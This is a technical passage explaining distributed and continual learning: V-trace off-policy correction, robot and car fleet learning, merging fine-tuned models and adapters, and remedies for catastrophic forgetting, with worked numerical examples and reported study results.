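Suppose a task has two steps and a reward of 1 at the end, with γ = 1. The learner's estimate is 0.5 at the start and 0.6 after the first step. The current policy is half as likely as the old one to take the first action and three times as likely to take the second, so the weights, capped at 1, are 0.5 and 1. The first step adds 0.5 × (0 + 0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. The second gives 1 × (1 + 0 − 0.6) = 0.4, which is halved to 0.2 because the current policy is half as likely to take the action that led there. Adding both to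 the starting estimate of 0.5 gives a target of 0.75. Without the correction, the target would be 1, as if the current policy were as likely as the old one to take these actions.

The cap stops the weights from growing too large but introduces an error. In the left-or-right example, V-trace would settle on a value of 1/3, between the old policy's 0.2 and the current policy's 0.6. Espeholt and colleagues accepted the error because a cap of 1 worked better in their tests than 10 or 100.

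In a laser-tag game, agents scored 31.3 on average with the V-trace correction and 5.0 with no correction. When the researchers took half of each batch from a store of older experience, scores rose slightly on all five test tasks with V-trace and fell on all five without it. V-trace needs the probability with which the actor chose each action, so actors must send that too. A person who takes over a robot by remote control can't supply it, which is one reason robot fleets often use other methods.

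IMPALA also tested whether one policy could learn many tasks. A single agent trained on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world scored 46.5 per cent, where 100 is human performance, compared with 44.5 per cent for 30 agents that each learned one task. On the 57 Atari games, which have less in common, a single agent averaged 177 per cent of the human score, while separate agents averaged 958 per cent, although a few games with very high scores inflate both averages.

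### Fourteen arms learning to grasp

Robots can't run faster than real time, so researchers who want more experience need more robots. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google made more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects over two months. In each attempt, the arm took a picture before every movement, and at the end it closed its gripper and checked automatically whether it had caught anything. Every picture became a training example for a network that predicts whether a given movement will lead to a successful grasp. To choose a movement, a program used the network to score 64 options, looked for better ones near the best six, and repeated this before the arm moved. The whole process ran two to five times a second.

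The arms were the same model, but their cameras were in slightly different positions and their fingers wore down unevenly. This variety made the network less dependent on any one camera position, and an arm could use new camera images to correct its aim. The network did better than a hand-designed system that had a carefully calibrated camera and a depth sensor.

*QT-Opt* (2018), also from Google, used reinforcement learning on 580,000 grasps by seven arms. Its policy picked up unfamiliar objects in 96 per cent of attempts, compared with 78 per cent for Levine's earlier method. The policy reached 87 per cent with stored experience alone, and the rest of the gain came after the arms collected another 28,000 grasps with newer versions of the policy. Per grasp, experience of the current policy's mistakes evidently helped much more than the stored data. Both Google results passed peer review.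 Grasping is unusually convenient, however, because an arm can check its own success and drop the object back to try again.

### Pooling across different robots

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, covering 22 types of robot and more than a million trajectories. The researchers trained models on data from nine types of robot arm and tested them in 3,600 trials on six robots. On five small datasets, a model trained on the pooled data had an average success rate 50 per cent higher than the laboratories' own methods, and it beat them on four of the five.

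Robots with plenty of their own data gained less. The table gives success rates for three such tests. The small network has 35 million weights and the large one 55 billion.

| Test | Small network, that robot's data only | Small network, pooled data | Large network, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

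Pooling made the small network worse in all three tests, probably because it lacked the capacity for so many robots. The large network beat the small specialised one in only one test and roughly matched it in the others. The large network had also trained on images and text from the web, so pooling does not explain all of its advantage.

A separate comparison is much stronger evidence that skills can move between robots. O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on tasks that appeared only in data from the WidowX arm. The large network succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time after training on data from Google's robot alone, and 75.8 per cent with the pooled data. When they left the main WidowX dataset out of the pool, success fell to 42.8 per cent. They did not test robots absent from the training data, and they give no rule for predicting when pooling will help. The work appeared at a peer-reviewed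 robotics conference in 2024.

When a policy moves to a different robot, what it sees, what its outputs mean and what it can reach all change. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a standard data format alone cannot remove these differences. O'Neill and colleagues converted every robot's actions into seven numbers for the gripper's position, angle and opening. But the numbers meant positions for some robots and speeds for others, so the same numbers could produce very different movements.

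More careful conversion can help. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) trained a policy on a six-joint arm and ran it on a seven-joint one. Because the policy output where the gripper should go and left the joints to each robot's own controller, success averaged 62.2 per cent on the new arm, against 63.9 per cent on the original, though the grippers' surroundings were otherwise nearly the same. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes another common design, in which robots share most of a network but each type has its own final part for producing actions.

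Robots may also learn from videos of one another without any record of the movements. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), a model that predicts both video and actions controlled a two-armed AgiBot robot. Training the model on videos of YAM, another two-armed robot, raised its average progress on unfamiliar tasks from 38.3 to 55.4 per cent. Both robots had simple two-fingered grippers. According to the review *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), transfer is still difficult between grippers and hands with many fingers, or between fixed arms and robots that move around.

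### Robots that improve from their own work

Several companies now train general robot policies on pooled data and then improve them with experience from robots at work. These policies are usually *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed robots to one learner. The robots worked on eight tasks, from restocking shop shelves to brewing tea, for about 60 robot-hours in total. The learner combined this experience with older data and sent out new weights every 50 training steps.

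| What the policy learned from | Four shop tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Stored successes, failures and practice as well | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| The fleet's new experience as well | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

New fleet experience accounted for 0.07 of the total gain of 0.19, mostly on the long tasks. Scores on the long tasks are averaged over the steps, with half a point for a step that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that 91 per cent of attempts succeeded. The results come from a preprint, and most of the researchers work for AgiBot, which makes the robots.

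*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), another preprint using AgiBot robots, tested fleets of different sizes. People first trained a policy for each task with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then worked without further human control, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure. The learner imitated only the successes, but it used the failures to decide how often to train on each part of them. It took about three seconds of images and joint positions from just before each failure, found the ten most similar stretches in successes from any robot in the fleet, and trained on those more often.

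The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in the fleet | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The final policies also scored an average of 16.7 percentage points higher than six people who operated the robots by remote control. Remote control is awkward, so this is weak evidence of how the robots compare with people using their own hands.

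Pooling did not always help. With eight robots, the policies for the stool and the phone box ended worse than they started. With 16 robots, the success rate for packing rose from 79.2 to 86.7 per cent, but it fell to 64.2 per cent when the learner sampled the fleet's successes at random instead of searching for relevant ones. Larger fleets generally did better, but they also collected more data because every robot worked for the same length of time. The experiment therefore can't show how much the variety of robots mattered.

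The researchers also varied how often the robots received new weights. Packing succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time with an update every 100 training steps, 86.7 per cent with one every 500 and 80.0 per cent with one every 1,500. With 120 tests of each policy, the difference between updating every 500 steps and every 1,500 could easily be chance.

### Labels, resets and breakdowns

In one day of packing phones, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. After each, someone had to record whether it had worked and put the manual, charger and phone back. If that took one minute per attempt, it would take 164 hours in total. The robots didn't need experts to demonstrate movements, but they all stopped while the operators had lunch. Outside the break, about 65 robots were working at any moment.

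The robots also broke down or lost their connections, with a new fault about every 22 minutes across the fleet. The system restarted only the affected robots, so the fleet lost 1.3 per cent of its time to faults. The researchers estimate that if each update had waited for every robot to finish an attempt, the fleet would have collected only a third as much experience.

The fleet worked for about 660 robot-hours that day. OpenAI said in 2018 that its Dota agents played about 180 years of games a day, roughly 2,400 times as much. Nobody has to tidy up after a simulated game, but a robot trained in simulation may encounter objects and forces that were simulated inaccurately.

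### What car companies say about their fleets

Cars on public roads can collect far more experience than laboratory robots, but most accounts of how companies use it come from the companies themselves. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described its methods at a research conference in June 2021. Tesla ran new networks in customers' cars in *shadow mode*, in which a network makes predictions but does not control the car. Engineers wrote 221 triggers that made a car save a short clip, for example when the camera and the radar disagreed. Tesla labelled the clips, retrained the network centrally and sent out the new weights. It repeated the process seven times, ending with a million ten-second videos.

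Triggers help with rare events, which would otherwise have almost no influence on the average. In 2019, Karpathy described a network that treated a bicycle on the back of a car as a separate vehicle. Engineers collected similar images from the fleet and trained the network on them. Tesla's examples show that a fleet can find unusual cases, but they are not controlled measurements of how much safer the cars became.

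Waymo, which operates driverless cars, described a similar loop in December 2025. The company says that its software flags poor driving in the fleet's records and generates better alternatives as training data, and that each new version is tested in simulation before release.

### Testing before every machine gets the update

Rare events make testing difficult as well as learning. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the number of miles n must satisfy

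(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)^n = 0.05

which gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Companies can learn sooner from simulations and minor crashes, but those are indirect evidence about deaths.

Even a robot that packs phones takes a long time to test thoroughly. Suppose an update doubles its failure rate from one attempt in 60 to one in 30. Engineers would need about 1,400 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, according to a standard statistical calculation. At 3.2 minutes per attempt, that is about 75 hours on one robot for each version, not counting resets. Neither 2026 fleet ran a test like that before each update, because the learner sent out weights far too often. That was tolerable with operators nearby, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly account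 for safety.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle. Both cars ran the same software, which wrongly predicted the pickup's movement. Waymo developed and tested a correction, began installing it on 20 December and finished updating the fleet on 12 January.

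## Merging models that were fine-tuned separately

Robots in a fleet keep returning to one shared set of weights, but companies that fine-tune a public model usually train their own copies for their own purposes and never exchange updates. An engineer can still try to combine the finished models by doing arithmetic on their weights, with little or no further training. Researchers call this *merging*. If it worked well, developers could train copies in different specialities for any length of time, then combine their skills in a few minutes.

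### Adding task vectors

Let W_0 be the weights of the base model and W_i the weights of the i-th fine-tuned copy. The copy's task vector is the difference between them:

τ_i = W_i − W_0

An engineer merges the copies by adding a weighted sum of their task vectors to the base:

W = W_0 + λ Σ α_i τ_i

Each α_i sets how much one copy counts, and λ scales the whole change. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model, and training raises it to 0.540 in one copy and 0.510 in another. The task vectors' entries for that weight are +0.040 and +0.010. With every α equal to 1, setting λ to 1/2 averages the copies and gives 0.525, while setting it to 1 adds both changes and gives 0.550. For an adapter, the task vector is the scaled product BA.

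*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) traces how these methods developed. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues introduced the *model soup*, an average of several fine-tuned versions of one model, and found that it generalised better than a single version. An engineer can average all the versions or build the soup greedily, adding a version only if it helps. Ilharco and colleagues then combined models trained for different tasks, a method they called *task arithmetic*. They also showed that subtracting a task vector (α = −1) can remove an ability.

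Yadav and colleagues designed TIES in 2023 to merge copies whose fine-tuning changed the same weight in opposite directions. It first resets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then picks the dominant direction and averages only the changes that agree with it. If three copies change a weight by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.3, the dominant direction is up, so TIES drops the −0.3 and raises the weight by 0.5. A plain average would raise it by only 0.23. Yadav and colleagues reported that the merged models consistently beat the models they came from. But Hitit and colleagues point out that most of the early tests used models such as BERT and T5, which are small by current standards.

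### Why the copies need the same starting point

Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a useless one. For example, a tiny network might have two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by an input weight, replaces a negative product with 0, and multiplies by an output weight. The network then adds the two results. In model A, the input weights are 1 and −1 and the output weights are 2 and 3, so an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of −1 gives 3. Model B has the same units in the opposite order, with input weights −1 and 1 and output weights 3 and 2, so it always gives the same output as model A. Averaging the two models makes both input weights 0, so the merged model outputs 0 for every input.

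The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and a network trained from random weights ends up with one by chance. A layer of just ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. *Permutation alignment* searches for the order of model B's units that best matches model A's and rearranges them before averaging the two models. In the example, it would swap model B's two units, making the average equal to model A. Large networks trained from different starting points also differ in what their units compute, so reordering can match them only approximately.

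Copies fine-tuned from one base model usually don't need this step, because their units start in the same order and fine-tuning tends to move the weights only a short way. Researchers can check by measuring the error along the straight line between two models:

W(t) = (1 − t) W_A + t W_B, for t from 0 to 1

Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if the error stays about as low along the straight line between their weights as it is at the two ends. Averaging such models is safe. Models that share part of their training path generally have this property, which fits McMahan and colleagues' finding that averaging two digit classifiers worked only if both had started from the same random weights.

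The starting point matters even between versions of the same model. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With four suitable adapters, the merged model scored 9.2 points below the unmerged one. When the set included an adapter trained on Llama 3, the previous version, it scored 21.7 points below. Such mistakes are common. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, only six had been trained on exactly the declared base model and also changed its weights by more than a trivial amount.

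### The arithmetic of ten courses

In Hinton's picture of the students who each take one course, everyone keeps sharing weights along the way. Suppose instead that ten copies study ten courses alone and merge once, at the end. Each task vector then has two parts:

τ_i = s + u_i

Here s is what every course teaches, such as how to lay out an answer, and u_i is what only course i teaches. The average of the ten task vectors is

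s + (1/10)(u_1 + … + u_10)

which keeps the shared part in full and a tenth of each course's own part. The sum is

10s + (u_1 + … + u_10)

which keeps each course's own part in full but applies the shared change ten times over.

The courses also disturb one another because they use many of the same weights. Suppose each course's own part has size 1, and each of the other nine courses disturbs it by 0.2 in a random direction. The disturbances partly cancel, so they typically add up to √9 × 0.2 = 0.6.

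| Merge of ten courses | Shared part (ideal: 1) | Each course's own part (ideal: 1) | Typical disturbance from the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (λ = 0.1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Half-strength sum (λ = 0.5) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sum (λ = 1) | 10 | 1 | 0.6 |

λ scales both what a course taught and the disturbance, so no choice of λ improves the ratio between them. With ten thousand courses, an average would keep a ten-thousandth of what each one taught. A sum would keep all of it, but the disturbance would be about 20 times as large.

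Merging ten thousand courses at once could work only if they barely overlapped. If each course disturbed the others by 0.001 instead of 0.2, the total disturbance would be only 0.1. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) proves something similar for a simple linear classifier: when the examples from different tasks are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), the merged adapter still gives the right answer the highest score on every task. Real subjects, such as algebra and physics, overlap much more.

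Data-parallel training avoids the problem by averaging after every step. A model merged once stops at the first average, which was only halfway to the right answers in the earlier example with two courses.

### What merged language models keep

The four suitable adapters that Aharon and colleagues merged had been trained for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

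| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unmerged | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Sum of the four adapters | 60.3 | 44.5 |
| Half-strength sum | 70.5 | 56.1 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 |

Adding the adapters at full strength damaged skills the model already had, as expected from the arithmetic. Halving them prevented the damage in mathematics, but the model solved only 92 programming problems instead of 103. None of the four adapters improved the GSM8K score when used alone, so merging them was unlikely to raise that score much and could lower it a lot. The mathematics adapter also changed the weights about ten times as much as any of the others, so it dominated the sum. Subtracting half of the mathematics adapter gave the best GSM8K score in a search on a small set of problems, but on the full tests it did no better than halving all four adapters.

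Hitit and colleagues tested merging on a larger scale, using 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models with three to eight billion weights. They measured average accuracy on 16 tests. Fewer than half of the individual versions beat their own base model. Merging two of them with task arithmetic made no difference on average, while merging all 12 improved on the base by about 1 per cent. For three of the four models, the merge of 12 also beat the best single version. TIES gained almost nothing. Two other, more elaborate methods, which rebuild the update from its main directions, got worse as the number of models grew and ended 2.4 and 5.4 per cent below the base.

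Hitit and colleagues offer an explanation that matches the arithmetic. They say task arithmetic in effect averages the task vectors, which keeps the merged model close to the base. Averaging would cancel many of the mistakes each version had picked up and keep the small improvement they had in common, but it would also dilute whatever was special about any one of them.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, turned this into a formula. Suppose the task vectors have an average μ and scatter around it with variance σ². For a model with a single weight, the expected error after averaging k of them is approximately

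L_0 + gμ + ½Hμ² + Hσ²/(2k)

where L_0 is the base model's error, g is the gradient at the base, and H is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Only the last term depends on k. With L_0 = 3, g = −2 and H, μ and σ all equal to 1, the error is 2.0 for one model, 1.6 for five and 1.55 for ten, and it never falls below 1.5. That floor depends only on μ, the part the models share. Their individual differences appear only in σ², as an error that averaging removes.

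They checked the formula on 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. For the main tests they fine-tuned nine copies of each base model on nine subjects, including algebra, physics and programming, and measured the error across the subjects for merges of one to nine copies. The curves fitted the formula closely. The first five copies brought about 85 per cent of the improvement and the first six about 90 per cent. Scores on ordinary tests were noisier and often stopped improving after about three copies. The results are encouraging, but the nine subjects probably had more in common than most jobs do. A single model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the solutions used for fine-tuning, so every copy would have learned the same style of reasoning.

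Weighting models more carefully adds little when they are unrelated. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 adapters that users had published for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tried to reuse them on 62 new tasks. They used 100 examples of each task to choose a separate weighting for each adapter. The merged models beat the base model but did little better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. When the merge included that new adapter, it hardly mattered which others were added, and adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well. This suggests that most of the extra benefit did not come from skills the published adapters had learned. Skills did transfer when the researchers trained adapters on closely related tasks.

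### Thirty people and their agents

Most of these experiments merged models trained on datasets. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, studied agents that learned from working with individual people, then tried to combine what the agents had learned. Thirty people each completed 20 tasks with an agent, 600 in all. Half of the participants were doctoral students in computer science, who wrote abstracts for research papers. The others had professional experience in data analysis and made charts.

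All the agents ran on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. In each occupation, five people worked with an agent that learned through its context. After every task, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned the person's corrections into notes and step-by-step instructions for the agent to read next time. Another five worked with an agent that learned through its weights. Training on pairs of attempts made its adapter more likely to produce the final, corrected version than the agent's first draft. The other five worked with an agent that did not adapt, which gave the researchers data for later comparisons.

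A program also turned each person's corrections into a list of criteria, such as a word limit or a readable legend. The researchers scored the agent's first draft for each task by the share of these criteria it met. At that point the agent had learned from earlier tasks but had received no help with the current one. The table gives the average scores.

| How the agent learned | Task | Without learning | With learning | After the person's corrections |
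|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Abstracts | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Context | Charts | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 |
| Weights | Abstracts | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| Weights | Charts | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 |

These gains range from 4.5 to 17.5 per cent of the starting score, although the paper gives the largest as 20.9 per cent. On 30 new tasks, the adapted agents beat the originals by 2.2 to 5.0 points. All the gains were statistically significant. They measure how much better the agents met written criteria that a language model helped produce and apply, which may differ from how satisfied the people would have been.

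The agents that learned through weights needed 62.6 per cent fewer input tokens than the context-based agents for abstracts and 88.3 per cent fewer for charts, because they did not have to reread their notes. They also wrote slightly less than the original agent, while the context-based agents wrote more.

The agents learned more from people's direct edits than from their typed messages. When the researchers adapted agents using only the messages, scores rose by 1.1 points for abstracts and 1.6 for charts. Adding people's direct edits to the files, plans and criteria raised the gains to 4.1 and 9.2 points.

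### Combining what five people taught

The researchers counted a criterion as shared if more than 60 per cent of the other people's lists covered it, and as personal otherwise. About 70 per cent of criteria were shared. One shared criterion was that an abstract should support its claims with numbers. Personal criteria included the use of numbered points, which one writer liked and another avoided.

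Three methods were used to build a single agent for everyone from the data of the five people in each occupation whose agent had not adapted. The first averaged five separately trained adapters, the second trained one adapter on all five people's data, and the third had Claude merge the five sets of notes into one. The table gives each method's change in score, in points, compared with the original agent.

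| Method | Abstracts: shared | Abstracts: personal | Abstracts: overall | Charts: shared | Charts: personal | Charts: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the adapters | 0.0 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +3.1 |
| Train on pooled data | −4.7 | +3.5 | −2.3 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| Merge the notes | −4.4 | +1.3 | −2.7 | +2.9 | −0.5 | +1.1 |

Averaging five adapters should keep all of the shared gain and a fifth of the personal gain. Agents that each learned from one person through changes to their weights had gained 1.9 points on shared criteria and 9.4 on personal ones for abstracts, and 8.8 and 13.8 for charts. The averaged adapter should therefore gain 1.9 points on both kinds of criteria for abstracts, and 8.8 on shared criteria and 2.8 on personal ones for charts.

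The prediction was close only for the personal criteria in charts, where the average gained 1.8 points. The shared gain, which averaging should have preserved, disappeared for abstracts and fell to less than half the predicted size for charts. The personal gain for abstracts was larger than predicted.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The individual gains come from other people, whose agents improved as they worked, so each correction addressed the agent's current mistakes. The merged adapters learned from corrections to an agent that never improved, and the researchers suspect that such feedback is less useful. A criterion also counts as personal even if half of the other people share it, and an average would keep much more than a fifth of such a criterion.

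The averaging method may also have weakened the shared part. The researchers say they averaged the adapters' parameters. If they averaged the A and B matrices separately, they could have lost changes that all five adapters had in common, as in the earlier example where two identical changes cancelled out. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) explains why this can happen. For any invertible matrix R, BR and R⁻¹A produce exactly the same change as B and A, so adapters trained separately can store the same skill in different numbers.

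Each merge involved only five people, and the researchers report no significance tests for the merges. In the main experiment, a gain of 3.7 points over 100 abstracts passed only the loosest of their three significance thresholds. The 1.0-point gain from averaging the abstract adapters could easily be chance, and so could the difference between averaging and pooled training for charts. The losses on shared criteria for abstracts are larger, at more than four points, and appeared with both pooled training and merged notes. The researchers suggest that the original agent already wrote well, which left less room for improvements that suit everyone.

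### When new adapters keep arriving

A company that merges its employees' adapters will keep getting new ones, and each one it adds to the merged model increases the interference. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) used averaging, TIES and DARE to merge adapters trained on up to four successive groups of tasks. DARE drops a random part of each task vector and enlarges the rest. With all three methods, performance fell as the number of adapters grew.

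In *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning*, Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) describe Share, a method that stores one common set of directions and a short list of coefficients for each task, instead of blending the adapters. Suppose three adapters change three weights by (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 0.1). All three are nearly multiples of (1, 1, 0), so Share could store that direction and the coefficients 2, 1 and 3, losing only the 0.1. When a new adapter arrives, Share rebuilds approximate versions of the old ones, finds the directions that best describe the old and new adapters together, and recalculates the coefficients for every task. This update needs no training data.

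Kaushik and colleagues tested Share on 500 public adapters for Mistral-7B, adding 50 at a time. They scored the model's answers by their overlap with reference answers and tracked 11 tasks as the collection grew. The score on the first task fell from 83.7 to 76.2 by the end, which is 91 per cent of its original value, and most of the loss came in the first few rounds. The other ten tasks kept between 95 and 100 per cent of their original scores. Share used about a hundredth of the memory that separate adapters would need.

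However, a stable score can still be low. In a separate experiment with six language tasks, Share learned from new data instead of finished adapters. On one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, it scored 68.4 per cent, and that score did not change as it learned four more tasks. A separate adapter for that task scored 86.8. Across all six tasks, Share averaged 78.7 and separate adapters 83.4. Share closed the gap only when the researchers let it retrain its coefficients on data from earlier tasks, which the original setup did not allow.

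Share lost more performance on tasks outside the collection it had learned from. It averaged 55.9 on nine such tasks, compared with 73.8 for adapters trained specifically for each one. Share did much better than TIES on these tasks, but it keeps separate coefficients for each task, so a system that uses it has to identify the task before choosing the coefficients.

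## Why learning something new can damage what a model already knows

Training a single model on each new subject in turn avoids merging, but the same weights hold everything the model has learned, so the changes that teach it one subject can undo another. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. The problem counted against neural networks as models of the human mind, because people learn one thing after another all their lives.

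### How a step on one task affects another

Call the old task A and the new one B, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of their errors at the current weights. A training step on B changes the weights by −ηg_B. If the step is small, the error on A changes by about

−η(g_A · g_B)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The step helps A if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and harms it if they point apart.

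Suppose a model has two weights, its error gradients on tasks A and B are g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−0.5, 1), and the learning rate η is 0.1. The product g_A · g_B is −0.5, so a training step on B raises A's error by about 0.05. The product of g_B with itself is 1.25, so the same step lowers B's error by about 0.125. The increase in A's error comes entirely from the first weight, which has to fall to improve A and rise to improve B.

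Training on both tasks at once would use the average gradient, (0.25, 0.5). That step lowers A's error by 0.025 and B's by 0.0375, which is less than a third of the drop B would get if trained alone. Ordinary training mixes many subjects into every batch, which prevents most forgetting in the same way.

When a model has finished learning A, A's gradient is usually close to zero, so the first step of training on B does little harm to A, but the damage grows as training continues. Suppose A's error is 4.5w² for a single weight w, which starts at its best value of 0, and training on B moves w towards 1. A's error is only 0.045 when w reaches 0.1, but it is 4.5 when w reaches 1. Training on A would pull w back more strongly the further it moved, but training on B alone never computes A's gradient.

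### Stability and plasticity

Researchers describe the problem as a trade-off between *stability*, keeping old abilities, and *plasticity*, the ability to gain new ones. A model with frozen weights is perfectly stable but cannot learn anything. Large training steps teach a model quickly but overwrite more of what it already knows.

A network can also lose plasticity after long training, so that it learns each new task less well than it would have at the start. One cause is units that output 0 for every input, because no gradient flows through them and their input weights stop changing. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in turn, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a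 simple linear model's. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps resetting a small share of the least useful units to new random weights.

Two common techniques also help a network keep its plasticity, according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's essay from Infinite Faculty. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Some researchers also suspect that networks lose less plasticity when their data changes gradually than when tasks switch suddenly.

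### What the standard remedies cost

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which means mixing some old data with the new. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues on language models with up to 10 billion weights. The models learned from new collections of text mixed with a small amount of the old, and got almost no worse on the old text.

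Replay takes a lot of work when there are many lessons. If a model rehearses one batch from every earlier lesson each time it learns a new one, 100 lessons require 4,950 extra batches, and 1,000 lessons require 499,500. For an agent, the old "data" may be a simulated shop with its own customers and scoring program, and the developer has to keep all of it running.

Some methods change the training step. Gradient Episodic Memory stores a few old examples, uses them to compute g_A, and removes the part of the new step that would harm A. In the two-weight example, it would replace (−0.5, 1) with (0, 1). A's error would stay the same, and B's would fall by 0.1 instead of 0.125. The method needs less old data than full replay but computes extra gradients at every step.

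*Elastic weight consolidation* needs no old data once training on A is over. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), where they compare it to a spring that holds each important weight near its old value. While learning B, the model minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

Here L_B is the error on B, w*_i is the value of weight i after training on A, λ sets the overall strength of the springs, and F_i is the importance of weight i to A. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes how to estimate F_i by squaring the gradient of the log probability the model gives the right answer, then averaging over examples. For an image classifier, 200 examples were enough.

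Suppose a model does best on task A when two weights are both 0, and their importances to A are 9 and 0.1. Task B's error is ½(w_1 − 1)² + ½(w_2 − 1)², which is lowest when both weights are 1. With λ = 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + F_i), where F_i is its importance, so the important weight ends at 0.1 and the other at 0.91. If the importances are accurate, A's error rises by only 0.09, compared with 4.55 if both weights had moved to 1. But B's error falls only from 1 to 0.41, when it could have reached 0.

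The developer also has to store an old value and an importance for every weight, which takes 32 gigabytes for a model with eight billion weights at two bytes per number. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes handling further tasks by either storing another set of numbers for each one or keeping a single running estimate. It is uncertain how well the penalty works over a long series of tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived it only for two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Ferenc Huszár later questioned whether it is suitable for more than two.

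Using a separate adapter for each lesson completely prevents interference between lessons, because training one adapter never changes the base weights or the other adapters. But the system then has to pick the right adapter for every request, and a task that needs two lessons may get only one. Training a single adapter on all the lessons removes the need to choose, but the model forgets again.

### Updating only a few memory slots

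Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to confine each lesson to a tiny part of the network. They took a language model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced the feed-forward part of one of its 22 layers with a *memory layer*, a table of a million slots that training can change. For each token, the model searches the table four times and reads the 32 best-matching slots each time.

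Training every slot that a lesson uses still caused forgetting, because some slots help with general matters such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for slots that a lesson uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. They gave slot i the score

(c_i / Σ c_j) × log((N + 1) / (n_i + 1))

where c_i is how often the current batch reads slot i, N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n_i is how many of those also read it. They used 1,000 such batches. Suppose one slot accounts for 10 of every 10,000 reads in the lesson, and 999 of the ordinary batches also use it. Its score is about 0.000001. A second slot accounts for only 5 of every 10,000 reads, but only nine ordinary batches use it, so it scores 0.0023. The second slot therefore ranks far above the first, although the lesson reads it only half as often. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores.

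In the main test, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, such as the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* (Vienna). The model trained on a batch of 64 paraphrases of each fact. With sparse memory, each step changed at most 500 slots, or about 0.04 per cent of the model's numbers. The model's score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, then fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with an adapter and 11 per cent with sparse memory, although it had learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

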